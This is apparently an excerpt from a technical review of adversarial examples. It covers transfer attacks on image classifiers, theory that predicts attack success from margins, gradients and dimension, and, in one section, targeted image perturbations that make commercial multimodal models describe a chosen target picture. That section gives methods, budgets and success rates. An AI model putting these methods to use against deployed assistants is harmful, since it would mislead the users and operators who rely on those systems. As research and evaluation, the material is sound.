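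Transfer also depends on the target label. Zhao and colleagues found that 83.8% of attacks transferred when the target was the class that the network ranked second on the clean image, compared with 52.8% when it was the class ranked last.

In a separate test with ten target classes, they compared two budgets, using either one ResNet or four ResNets of different depths as surrogates:

| Victim | Surrogates | 8/255 | 16/255 |
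|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | one | 44.5% | 75.9% |
| VGG-16 | one | 46.8% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | four | 92.6% | 99.4% |
| VGG-16 | four | 87.0% | 97.7% |

Halving epsilon lowers the success rate by 26 to 31 points with one surrogate but only 7 to 11 with four. A perturbation that works on several networks is more likely to work on another, so adding surrogates can partly make up for a smaller epsilon. The ranking of attacks also depends on epsilon. A rival method that trains an image generator for each target class did better on DenseNet-121 at 16/255 (79.6%) but worse at 8/255 (37.5%).

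Removing the limit on perturbation size doesn't guarantee that a targeted attack will transfer to another network. When Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and put no limit on the change, 84.1% of the images made on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on DenseNet-121 and 74.2% did on VGG-16. Many of these images visibly contained patterns of the target class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that targeted transfer relies on features that different networks and people all associate with the target, while an untargeted attack can exploit features that mean nothing to people.

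*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports an attack on the internal representations of CIFAR-10 networks instead of their input images. Raising epsilon made the attack stronger on the network used to compute it but did not improve transfer to other networks. One likely reason is that separately trained networks encode the same image differently, so a direction in one network's representations may mean nothing in another's.

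More recent attacks on ImageNet classifiers still run for many steps, but with a refined search. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a fine-tuning stage to existing attacks. With random targets, this raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack crafted on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. Against Inception v3, the rate rose only from 2.3% to 16.2%, so transfer between some pairs of models remains difficult. A 2026 benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, runs untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300.

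Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, with images made on four different networks. On 100 images, untargeted attacks succeeded 51% of the time and targeted attacks 18%. The service returns up to ten labels per image. A targeted attack counted as a success if the chosen label appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted one only if the correct label was missing from it. Counting only the top label could not have narrowed the gap.

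### Models that answer in words

A multimodal language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o takes a picture and a question as input and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so attackers usually specify the target with a second picture. They try to make the model describe the first picture as if it were the second.

The surrogates are publicly available image encoders such as CLIP's, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. In its basic form, the attack solves

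maximize the average of cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is an encoder, the average runs over all the surrogates, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The attack transfers if the victim's own encoder also treats the two pictures as similar.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates at 16/255 of 95% on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and 94% on o1, but 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main change was to match randomly chosen parts of the picture instead of the whole. Matching whole pictures brought the embeddings closer together on the surrogates but transferred worst, which suggests that it overfitted the perturbation to them.

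Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested a later attack on newer models. It filters fine-grained detail out of the gradient, since that detail tends to be specific to the surrogate. The last column below is its average over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the other columns are from Li and colleagues:

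| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 4% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% | 28% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% | 60% |
| 32/255 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 80% |

Each column comes from 100 images or pairs of images. The last column uses a stricter test of success, so only the trends are comparable. Success rises with epsilon for every model, but the epsilon needed for substantial success varies widely. On GPT-4o, most of the increase comes between 4/255 and 8/255, while most attacks on Claude 3.5 still fail at 16/255.

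More steps also help, up to a point. At an epsilon of 16/255, Yuan and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 29% after 50 steps, 49% after 100, 60% after 300 and 62% after 500. After a few hundred steps, doubling epsilon raises the success rate far more than running the attack for longer.

A larger change helps only if it has the right content. In Li and colleagues' comparison at 16/255, an older attack changed pixel values by an average of about 15 levels and succeeded on 9% of images against GPT-4o, while their own attack averaged less than 8 levels and succeeded on 95%. Failed attacks often still affected the answer. Gemini 2.0 described 45% to 76% of the failed images from three older attacks vaguely, depending on the attack, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

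### What counts as the chosen answer

A targeted attack on a classifier either produces the chosen label or doesn't, but a description can partly match the target. Researchers therefore have to decide how close a match counts as success.

One way to measure success is to count keywords. Li and colleagues listed several for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and used GPT-4o to check the victim's description for them or close synonyms. When epsilon doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the share of GPT-4o's descriptions that matched at least a quarter of the keywords rose from 74% to 82%, the share that matched at least half rose from 50% to 54%, and the share that matched all of them rose from 12% to 13%. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) also reports separate success rates for an exact match with the target text and for a looser overlap in words.

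The more common method is a similarity rating. The victim model describes both the attacked picture and the target picture, and another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. Under their instructions to the rating model, a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means the descriptions differ but share a general theme, and only scores from 0.5 up require the same subject. A picture of a dog on a beach could therefore count as a success when the target was a surfer.

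A looser criterion raises the success rate at a given epsilon because it accepts more answers. If S is the set of answers that count, the budget needed for input x is

ε_S(x) = min of ε_k(x) over all k in S

and adding answers to S can only lower this minimum. In the original toy classifier, forcing C takes a budget of 0.10, but if B also counts, 0.05 is enough.

The same attacked images can therefore support very different claims. These are the success rates of Li and colleagues' attack at 16/255 with four thresholds. They measured the first three models themselves, and Yuan and colleagues measured the other three, in both cases with 1,000 images:

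| Victim | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.3% | 44.4% | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 23.4% | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 26.8% | 13.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 49.2% | 29.1% | 3.0% |

The claim of over 90% depends on the loosest threshold and a sample of 100 images. With 1,000 images, the rate on GPT-4o is 87% at that threshold, and 61% if the description must have the same subject as the target. This is still a serious weakness, but the attacker is far from having full control over what the model writes.

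A threshold of 0.3 can also count attacks that barely work as successes. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks on Google's open model Gemma 3. Between 54% and 68% of the images scored above 0.3, but only 9% to 16% scored above 0.5. On most other models, the same attacks rarely scored above 0.3. Gemma's descriptions may have been general enough to resemble many targets. Scoring unaltered pictures the same way would show how many matches occur by chance.

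### Newer models and stronger attacks

The commercial models that Li and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and Gemini 2.0) all have newer versions, which are not consistently harder to attack. At the 0.5 threshold, their attack's success rate fell from 61% on GPT-4o to 23% on GPT-5.4, but rose from 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 49% on Claude Opus 4.6. The two teams' set-ups may differ slightly, but probably not by enough to explain such a large increase on Claude.

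Attacks have improved as well. At 16/255 and the same threshold, Yuan and colleagues' attack reached 45% on GPT-5.4, 51% on Gemini 3 Flash and 77% on Claude Opus 4.6. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

The most recent models in these studies are from August 2026. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* used five surrogates and varied the picture's brightness and colour balance during the search. When a score of at least 0.5 counted as success, its success rates at 16/255 were 56% to 61% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. On six slightly older commercial models it averaged 75%, compared with 35% for Li and colleagues' attack. OpenAI, Anthropic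 and Google have released newer models, so these rates may not apply to their current products.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports higher figures on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack first finds the regions of the picture that matter most by covering parts of it and observing how a model's description changes. It reached up to 97% when it queried the victim model for this step, and up to 93% when it queried an open model instead. Both figures are best results, not averages, and only the 93% comes from a pure transfer attack.

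The number of surrogates affects the success rate here, as it does for classifiers. When Yuan and colleagues used one encoder instead of three, their success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6.

Letting the victim reason before it answers makes little difference. The rates on the reasoning versions of these three models were within 3 points of those on the standard versions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives and that later reasoning can't recover the lost evidence. In some tests in *Pushing the Frontier*, OpenAI's o3 flagged part of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final description was still close to the target.

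Yuan and colleagues lightly blurred 100 attacked pictures before submitting them to the models. The attack's success rate fell from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6. JPEG compression had almost no effect. The researchers did not test an attacker who expects the blur and accounts for it when searching for a perturbation, so these figures probably overstate how much protection blurring would give.

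## Predicting success from margins and gradients

All the success rates so far come from running attacks. Someone with access to the network's parameters can make a first estimate of success without an attack by computing, at the unaltered input, the margin over another class and how fast that margin can shrink as the features change.

### The first-order rule

Let m be the margin of the predicted class over some other class k, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the input. If the network is nearly linear around x, a change δ turns the margin into

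m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g · δ

The attacker wants g · δ to be as negative as the budget allows. The largest possible fall is ε times a number called the dual norm of g:

‖g‖* = max of g · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

So the rule predicts that class k catches up when

ε · ‖g‖* ≥ m

or in other words when ε reaches m / ‖g‖*. For an untargeted attack, the prediction is the smallest of these ratios over all the wrong classes.

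The dual norm depends on which norm limits the attacker. Under an l-infinity constraint, the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, so every entry of the gradient contributes and the dual norm is the l1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Under an l2 constraint, the dual norm is also the l2 norm. Under an l1 constraint, the attacker does best by changing only the most sensitive feature, so the dual norm is the largest absolute entry. In general, the dual of the lp norm is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives from Hölder's inequality.

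In the toy classifier, A's margin is 0.5 over B and 2.0 over C. A's weights are all zero, so the margin over B shrinks at rates given by B's weights, (4, −4, 1, −1), and the margin over C shrinks at rates given by C's weights, (−5, 5, 5, −5).

| Budget measured in | Dual norm for B | B's threshold | Dual norm for C | C's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.10 |
| l2 | 5.83 | 0.086 | 10 | 0.20 |
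| l1 | 4 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.40 |

The first row matches the thresholds found earlier by hand. Raising only the first feature by 0.125 confirms the l1 figure for B, because B's logit rises by 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 and ties with A's.

DeepFool uses the same ratio to decide how far to step. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues prove in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) that the ratio is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. On a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the ratio can be too high or too low.

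A proof in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that the true threshold is at most twice the predicted one if the gradient changes by no more than a third of its starting length along the attack's path. An l2 attacker who moves against the starting gradient for twice the predicted distance then reduces the margin by at least 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 of its starting value. The margin becomes negative, so the label changes.

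### A prediction for a whole test set

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) to predict how the number of errors grows with epsilon. They measured adversarial error, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, and focused on very small values of epsilon.

They begin with an l2 version of FGSM, which moves the input a distance ε straight along the gradient of the loss. For small ε, each logit changes at a roughly constant rate:

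z_j(x′) ≈ z_j(x) + ε · Γ_j(x)

Here Γ_j(x) is the rate for class j along the attack's direction. Number the classes by their logits on the clean input, so that class 1 is the prediction and class 2 the runner-up, and write Δ_1j for the margin of class 1 over class j. Class j then catches up at

ε_j(x) = Δ_1j(x) / (Γ_j(x) − Γ_1(x))

if the denominator is positive, and never if it isn't. The smallest of these thresholds is the prediction for that input.

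On the toy input, the rates are 0 for A, 5.4 for B and −1.5 for C. B catches up with A at an epsilon of 0.5/5.4 = 0.093, while C falls further behind. The true l2 threshold for B is slightly lower, at 0.086, because the gradient of the loss also depends partly on C and so doesn't point along the shortest route to B.

The rates differ from image to image and are hard to work with mathematically. Cubuk and colleagues therefore replace them with their averages over the dataset, a simplification called a mean-field approximation. They also keep only the runner-up, which gives

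ε(x) ≈ Δ_12(x) / (average Γ_2 − average Γ_1)

The denominator is now a single constant for the whole network, so images with the smallest margins fail first. The share of images that fail at budget ε is the share whose margin is below ε times that constant.

On the MNIST test images, the prediction using individual rates matched the measured thresholds most closely when those thresholds were small. The averaged prediction was less accurate but still correlated strongly with the measurements.

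### Near-ties between classes

The remaining question is how many images have a very small margin. Cubuk and colleagues treat the logits as independent random draws from one distribution and work out the chance that the top logit and the j-th logit are a small distance Δ apart. For that to happen, the j − 2 logits ranked between them must fall inside the gap, and each does so with a probability roughly proportional to Δ. The density of such gaps near zero is therefore

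P(Δ_1j) ≈ C · Δ_1j^(j−2)

where C is a constant that depends on the network and on j. For the runner-up, j is 2 and the power is zero. No other logit has to fit into the gap, so the density approaches a constant instead of vanishing, and there are always some images on which the network is almost undecided between two classes.

When the density of margins is constant, the error grows in proportion to ε. Suppose 2% of images have margins between 0 and 0.1, spread evenly, and the attack reduces the margin at an average rate of 10 per unit of ε. An ε of 0.005 then closes margins of up to 0.05, so the attack succeeds on 1% of the images, and an ε of 0.01 raises that to 2%. The error stops growing proportionally once ε is large enough that the margins it reaches are no longer evenly spread or the logits no longer respond linearly.

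### The measured exponents

To test this, Cubuk and colleagues fitted curves of the form A · ε^B to the measured error. The theory predicts an exponent B of 1. These are their results, with epsilon in brightness levels:

| Networks | Attack | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers, ε below 0.2 | FGSM | 0.9–1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet, ε up to 1 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| MNIST, many random designs | FGSM | 0.9–1.2 |
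| MNIST with shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| MNIST, one fully connected network | l2 version of FGSM | 1.1 |
| The same MNIST network | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
| The same MNIST network | one step towards the least likely class | 2.3 |
| ImageNet classifiers | one step towards the least likely class | 1.8–2.2 |

With an exponent of 1, doubling epsilon doubles the error. With 1.3 it multiplies the error by about 2.5, and with 2.3 by almost 5.

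The shuffled-label network had memorized random labels for its training images, so it had learned nothing general about digits. Its error on those images grew in nearly the same way, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on what the labels mean or on how well the network generalizes.

An exponent near 1 is weaker evidence for the full theory than this range of networks suggests. If the thresholds of a test set are spread smoothly and their density doesn't fall to zero near epsilon = 0, the error will grow linearly at small epsilon, whatever produced the thresholds. Independent logits are one way to get such a spread, but many other assumptions would give the same exponent.

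The fits also cover only tiny perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, these are less than a fifth of a brightness level, so the fits apply only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

The error levelled off at larger budgets, where Cubuk and colleagues suggest a second mechanism takes over. FGSM overshoots at large budgets, which may explain part of the plateau.

### Which wrong class comes first

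The theory considers only the runner-up class because, in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at epsilons below 50 levels, it was the first to catch up with the predicted class. An attacker who can see the clean image's logits can therefore usually predict which error a small untargeted attack will cause.

The 95% figure is for the first class to overtake the correct one. A step that continues past this point can end in a third class, as happened with the toy classifier, where changing epsilon changed the predicted class.

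### Adversarially trained networks at tiny budgets

At an epsilon of 0.2 levels, every ImageNet model that Cubuk and colleagues studied had an adversarial error of 10% to 25%. NASNet-A, which was not adversarially trained but had the highest clean accuracy, had a lower error than adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. One-step adversarial training helped at epsilons between 0.2 and 32 levels and made little difference below 0.2.

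Under the first-order rule, this could happen if adversarial training reduces the gradient and the margins together, because an image with a margin close to zero fails at a tiny budget even if its gradient is small. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because NASNet-A has a different design from the two Inception networks.

### What near-ties imply for a chosen label

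The density formula implies that, for a small budget ε, the share of images on which a targeted attack can reach the j-th class is proportional to ε^(j−1). This is inferred by integrating the density from zero to ε and is not a result that Cubuk and colleagues report.

| Rank of the target on the clean image | Share within reach grows as | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | ε | 1/2 as many images |
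| 3rd | ε² | 1/4 |
| 4th | ε³ | 1/8 |
| 10th | ε⁹ | 1/512 |

If this is right, an attacker with a very small budget can occasionally make the model predict the runner-up class but almost never a low-ranked one. The tenth class, for example, can be nearly tied with the top class only if the eight classes ranked between them are also close to the top.

Forcing a specific error should no longer be so much harder than causing any error at ordinary perturbation sizes, where the attacker doesn't depend on images whose logits are nearly tied. Carlini and Wagner needed about twice as large an l-infinity change to force the hardest CIFAR-10 label as to force the easiest. The formula describes the few images that are nearly tied before the attack, while their attack worked on nearly all images by changing the logits substantially.

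The attacks aimed at the least likely class don't test this prediction, because the experiments counted any wrong label as an error, even if it wasn't the target. The measured exponent of 2.3 on MNIST therefore doesn't contradict the formula, which would give 9 for reaching the tenth-ranked class.

That explains why the exponent is much lower than 9, but not why it is higher than 1, which Cubuk and colleagues call anomalous. A possible reason is that an attack aimed at a distant class benefits little from near-ties. If B's logit in the toy classifier were 1.99 instead of 1.5, an untargeted attack would succeed at an l-infinity budget of 0.001. The attack aimed at C would still need 0.10 because it lowers B's logit.

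Something similar can happen in a network with a softmax. When the top two classes each have about 50% probability, the loss for a third class pushes both logits down with equal weight, so the gap between them may hardly change. If the first-order effect on the gap cancels, a curvature term proportional to ε² remains, and an even spread of margins then gives an exponent of 2. The density formula also gives 2 for j = 3, as if the third-ranked class had to be close to the top too. Both explanations are speculative. If any first-order effect on the runner-up remains, the error would again be proportional to ε at the smallest values of ε.

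### How well the assumptions hold

Logits in a trained network are not independent. A picture that raises the logit of one dog breed usually raises those of similar breeds, so several related classes can be close together more often than the formula predicts. Cubuk and colleagues compared the gaps in NASNet-A's logits on ImageNet with those in 5 million sets of ten independent random numbers. The distributions had similar shapes for the second, third and fourth classes. For lower ranks, the measured powers were typically not whole numbers, which they attribute to correlations between logits. The theory is therefore least reliable when predicting how hard it is to reach a low-ranked target, while its prediction for the runner-up barely depends on independence.

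Using an average response for every image is a stronger simplification. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) applied DeepFool to 16,500 ImageNet pictures and measured the ratio of the relative change in the logits to the relative change in the image. They used two older networks. The ratio averaged about 100 on AlexNet but ranged from 12 to 651, and on VGG-19 it ranged from 16 to 825. These figures cover all the logits, not just the margin, but a fifty-fold range makes it hard to trust one average for individual images.

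The response may also depend on the margin. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derives a change in the logit gap that depends quadratically on the gaps before the attack, so confident predictions would respond much more strongly than uncertain ones. Assuming a constant response has little effect on the predicted success rate at tiny budgets, because all the images that fail have margins near zero. At larger budgets, the same assumption would underestimate how quickly confident predictions fail.

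The logit margin can rank images well from fragile to robust without any gradient. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) studies whether images with smaller margins are also closer to the decision boundary, a property it calls margin consistency. It tests adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and flags images as vulnerable to attack when their margin falls below a cut-off. The evidence is limited to these networks, and it supports using the margin to predict which images fail at smaller epsilons more than to predict the epsilon at which each one fails.

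Margins alone can't be used to compare how easily different networks are fooled. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant scales each margin m and its gradient g by the same factor, so the ratio m / ‖g‖* stays the same and the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

This casts doubt on a defence that Cubuk and colleagues derived from their theory. They penalised uncertain predictions during training to make near-ties rarer. Fewer MNIST images then had small margins, and accuracy improved under white-box attacks but not significantly under black-box attacks. A possible explanation is that the penalty worked partly by enlarging the logits, which weakened the cross-entropy gradients that the white-box attacks followed, as in the ballot classifiers. Cubuk and colleagues did not test this.

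### Larger images and larger gradients

Under the first-order rule, a network with a fixed margin is easier to fool when the dual norm of its gradient is larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) studies how this norm depends on the number of features d, using the loss instead of the margin. To first order, an lp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the lq norm of the loss gradient.

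In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the effect of an l-infinity attack grows in proportion to the number of features, d, if the average absolute weight stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this average shrinks as d grows. Developers usually start training with random weights of typical size near 1/√d, so that signals keep a similar strength from layer to layer. The absolute values of d such weights add up to roughly d × 1/√d = √d. Doubling the height and width of an image therefore quadruples the number of features but only doubles the effect of the attack.

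They prove that this square-root growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proofs don't cover the residual connections that every ResNet uses to carry a signal past one or more layers. For an l2 attack, the gradient norm doesn't grow with d. But changing every pixel by the same amount produces an l2 length that grows as √d, so the result is the same if the budget also grows as √d.

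To test the prediction on trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which multiplies the number of features by up to 64 without adding information. They trained a separate network for each size. After ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the attacks succeeded more often on larger images. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and eventually removed it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

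High resolution can be a weakness, but on a 12-class set of real ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained networks achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness at the full 256 by 256 pixels than on shrunken copies.

In a separate test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods, including gradient penalties and one-step and multi-step adversarial training. Whatever the method, a network's average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable it was. This is good evidence for the first-order rule at small budgets. This test used a budget of 0.5% of the brightness range, or 1.3 levels, and the test on image size used only 0.08%, or 0.2 levels, both well below the usual 8 levels.

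These results place the cause in the classifier's gradients. Other theories derive a dependence on dimension from how the data are distributed in space.

### Attackers who control part of the input

Godfrey and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker can change only some of the features. The first-order rule has a simple answer for a linear classifier: keep the margin, and compute the dual norm from the weights the attacker controls. If the attacker controls a random d of the n features, the dual norm shrinks on average by a factor of about (d/n)^(1/q). Success should then depend on epsilon and d only through the product

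ε · (d/n)^(1/q)

For an l-infinity budget, q is 1, so an attacker with a tenth of the features needs ten times the epsilon. For an l2 budget, q is 2, so the same attacker needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much.

Suppose the toy classifier had only the classes A and B, and the attacker controlled two of the four features. The formula predicts an l-infinity threshold of 0.10, twice the usual 0.05. Here are the actual thresholds:

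| Features controlled | Sum of absolute weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 8 | 0.0625 |
| One of the first two, one of the last two | 5 | 0.10 |
| Third and fourth | 2 | 0.25 |

Averaged over the six possible pairs, the sum of weights is 5, half of 10. The formula is right on average when features are chosen at random, but an attacker who can pick the most sensitive ones does better.

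Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on a small MNIST network, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each image they drew a random set of features, ran 16 steps of PGD on those features alone, and repeated this over a grid of budgets and set sizes. They scaled the step size to the budget, because some standard settings had left part of a large budget unused. The success curves for different set sizes were far apart when plotted against epsilon but almost coincided when plotted against the product above, in both l-infinity and l2.

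This is a stricter test than checking for an exponent near 1, because the theory predicts a different scaling for each norm and the measurements matched both predictions. Godfrey and colleagues did not try to identify the shape of the common curve, but they describe Cubuk and colleagues' findings on epsilon as qualitatively similar to their own.

The formula was less accurate for l1 budgets. For these, 1/q is zero, so the share of features the attacker controls shouldn't matter, but in the experiments it mattered when the attacker controlled few of them. Some l1 curves on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also fell at the largest budgets, and Godfrey and colleagues take this as a sign that PGD may not have worked properly.

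The formula must also fail eventually because pixel brightness has a limited range. To match an attack that changes every pixel value by 8 levels (8/255), an attacker who changes only 3% of the values would have to change each one by 267 levels, but the largest possible change is 255.

### Paraphrased text

An attack on text needs a different measure of perturbation size, because a sentence has no pixel values. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses two language models. Sentence-BERT represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, and the budget η limits how far a paraphrase may move in this representation. FinBERT, the model under attack, labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral.

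Their condition for a changed label has the same form as the rule for images:

η · s(x) > margin

where s(x) is the furthest that a paraphrase can push FinBERT's score towards the boundary for each unit of change in meaning, according to a linear approximation. The margin divided by s(x) is the predicted threshold for the sentence. The share of sentences with a predicted threshold below η, plotted against η, is what they call the attackability curve. It is a success curve computed from margins and sensitivities instead of from attacks.

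s(x) measures only movement towards the boundary, and this restriction matters. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also computed the largest possible shift of FinBERT's internal representation in any direction. It was typically 5 to 11 times as large as the shift towards the boundary, and a bound based on this larger shift was almost useless over most budgets.

They tested the predictions on 185 sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly, with a median of 35 machine-generated paraphrases each. The predicted thresholds distinguished sentences whose label a paraphrase within a typical budget could flip from the rest, with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The rank correlation between the predicted thresholds and the smallest change that flipped the label was 0.58. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper says it covers only the 184 sentences whose label flipped, but its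 search results imply that far fewer did.

The curve greatly overestimated the success rate. It rose to 97% of sentences, but the available paraphrases flipped only 39%. Part of the gap exists because a few dozen paraphrases can't cover every way to reword a sentence, so better searches might find more flips. The linear approximation also overstates the effect of a paraphrase. In a test with continuous changes to the words, the prediction was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03, beyond which the real effect was smaller than predicted. The actual paraphrases were all at least about 0.25 from their originals. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they suggest that even the mildest rewording is well outside the range where the linear approximation is accurate.

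## Predicting success from the geometry of many dimensions

The first-order rule requires the margins and gradients of a particular network. Other theories are meant to predict attack success for every classifier from the number of features and how images are spread through the input space. These theories rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a set fills at least half of such a space, almost every point outside the set is close to it.

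### Concentration of measure

Suppose every value in an image is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels the image "bright" if the average is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The average of n such numbers has a standard deviation of 0.289/√n, so for large n it is nearly always very close to 0.5. An attacker can change the label by shifting every value by the small amount that separates the average from 0.5. For a gap of one standard deviation, the figures are:

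| Colour image | Values (n) | Shift per value, in brightness levels | l2 length of the change | Typical l2 distance between two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 23 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 283 |

As images get larger, the l2 distance to the boundary stays the same while the distance between images grows. The boundary is therefore closer relative to the distance between images, and reaching it takes a smaller change per pixel value.

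Changing the shape of the decision boundary doesn't help much. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the classical result that, of all sets covering half of a sphere's surface, a hemisphere has the least surface within a given distance of it. On a globe, the northern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) south of the equator together cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of the same width cover more than 99.5%.

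### The inevitability argument

Shafahi and colleagues use a similar result for the cube to limit how robust any classifier can be. Their argument has three premises:

1. Every image is a point in a cube of n values between 0 and 1.
2. The images of a class c have a probability density that never exceeds a finite number U. If they spread evenly over the cube, U is 1. The more they crowd together, the larger U is.
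3. The classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and the region it labels c fills at most half the cube.

The third premise is mild, since at most one class can have more than half the cube.

The points with other labels then fill at least half the cube. By concentration of measure, the points more than an l2 distance ε from all of them have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). An image of class c is both correctly classified and safe from attack only if it lies in this small volume. Since the density is at most U, the share of class c that lies there is at most U times the volume. The share of images that the classifier gets wrong, either on the clean image or after a change of at most ε, is therefore at least

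1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

| l2 budget ε | Guaranteed share if U = 1 | Guaranteed share if U = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | none |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | none |
| 1.5 | 99.99% | none |
| 2.0 | over 99.99% | 72% |
| 2.5 | over 99.99% | 99.98% |

If the images in CIFAR-10 were spread evenly over the cube, the benchmark's l2 budget of 0.5 would be enough to fool any classifier on at least 85% of them. With a larger U, the guaranteed minimum stays at zero up to a certain epsilon and then rises abruptly, which Shafahi and colleagues call a phase transition. Because the formula gives only a minimum, this is consistent with the linear growth that Cubuk and colleagues found at tiny budgets.

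The argument is much weaker for l-infinity budgets. Suppose a classifier labels each image by whether one particular brightness value is above 0.5. On random images, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can change the label only if that value is within 0.031 of the boundary, which is true about 6% of the time. An l2 budget of 0.5 can change the label every time, because the attacker can apply the whole change to that one value. Geometry alone therefore doesn't make every classifier vulnerable to small l-infinity changes, even if its images fill the cube evenly. Shafahi and colleagues likewise found that their l-infinity bound is close to the best possible.

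### Enlarged digits

The limit depends on U as well as the number of features, and U can change with that number. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies. They prove that if every classifier on the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for a share p of the images, every classifier on the enlarged digits has them within bε for the same share. The converse also holds. The l2 length of the images also grows by a factor of b, so the mean squared error (MSE) at the limit stays the same. Copying pixels crowds the images together, and U grows just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

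They then trained networks on the same digits at several image sizes. With ordinary training, the networks were easier to fool on larger images. With adversarial training, the curve of attack success against epsilon became twice as wide each time the image's side doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit. They suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to that limit, but the doubling is weak evidence for this, because it would also appear if training had found equally good classifiers at every size, all well short of the limit.

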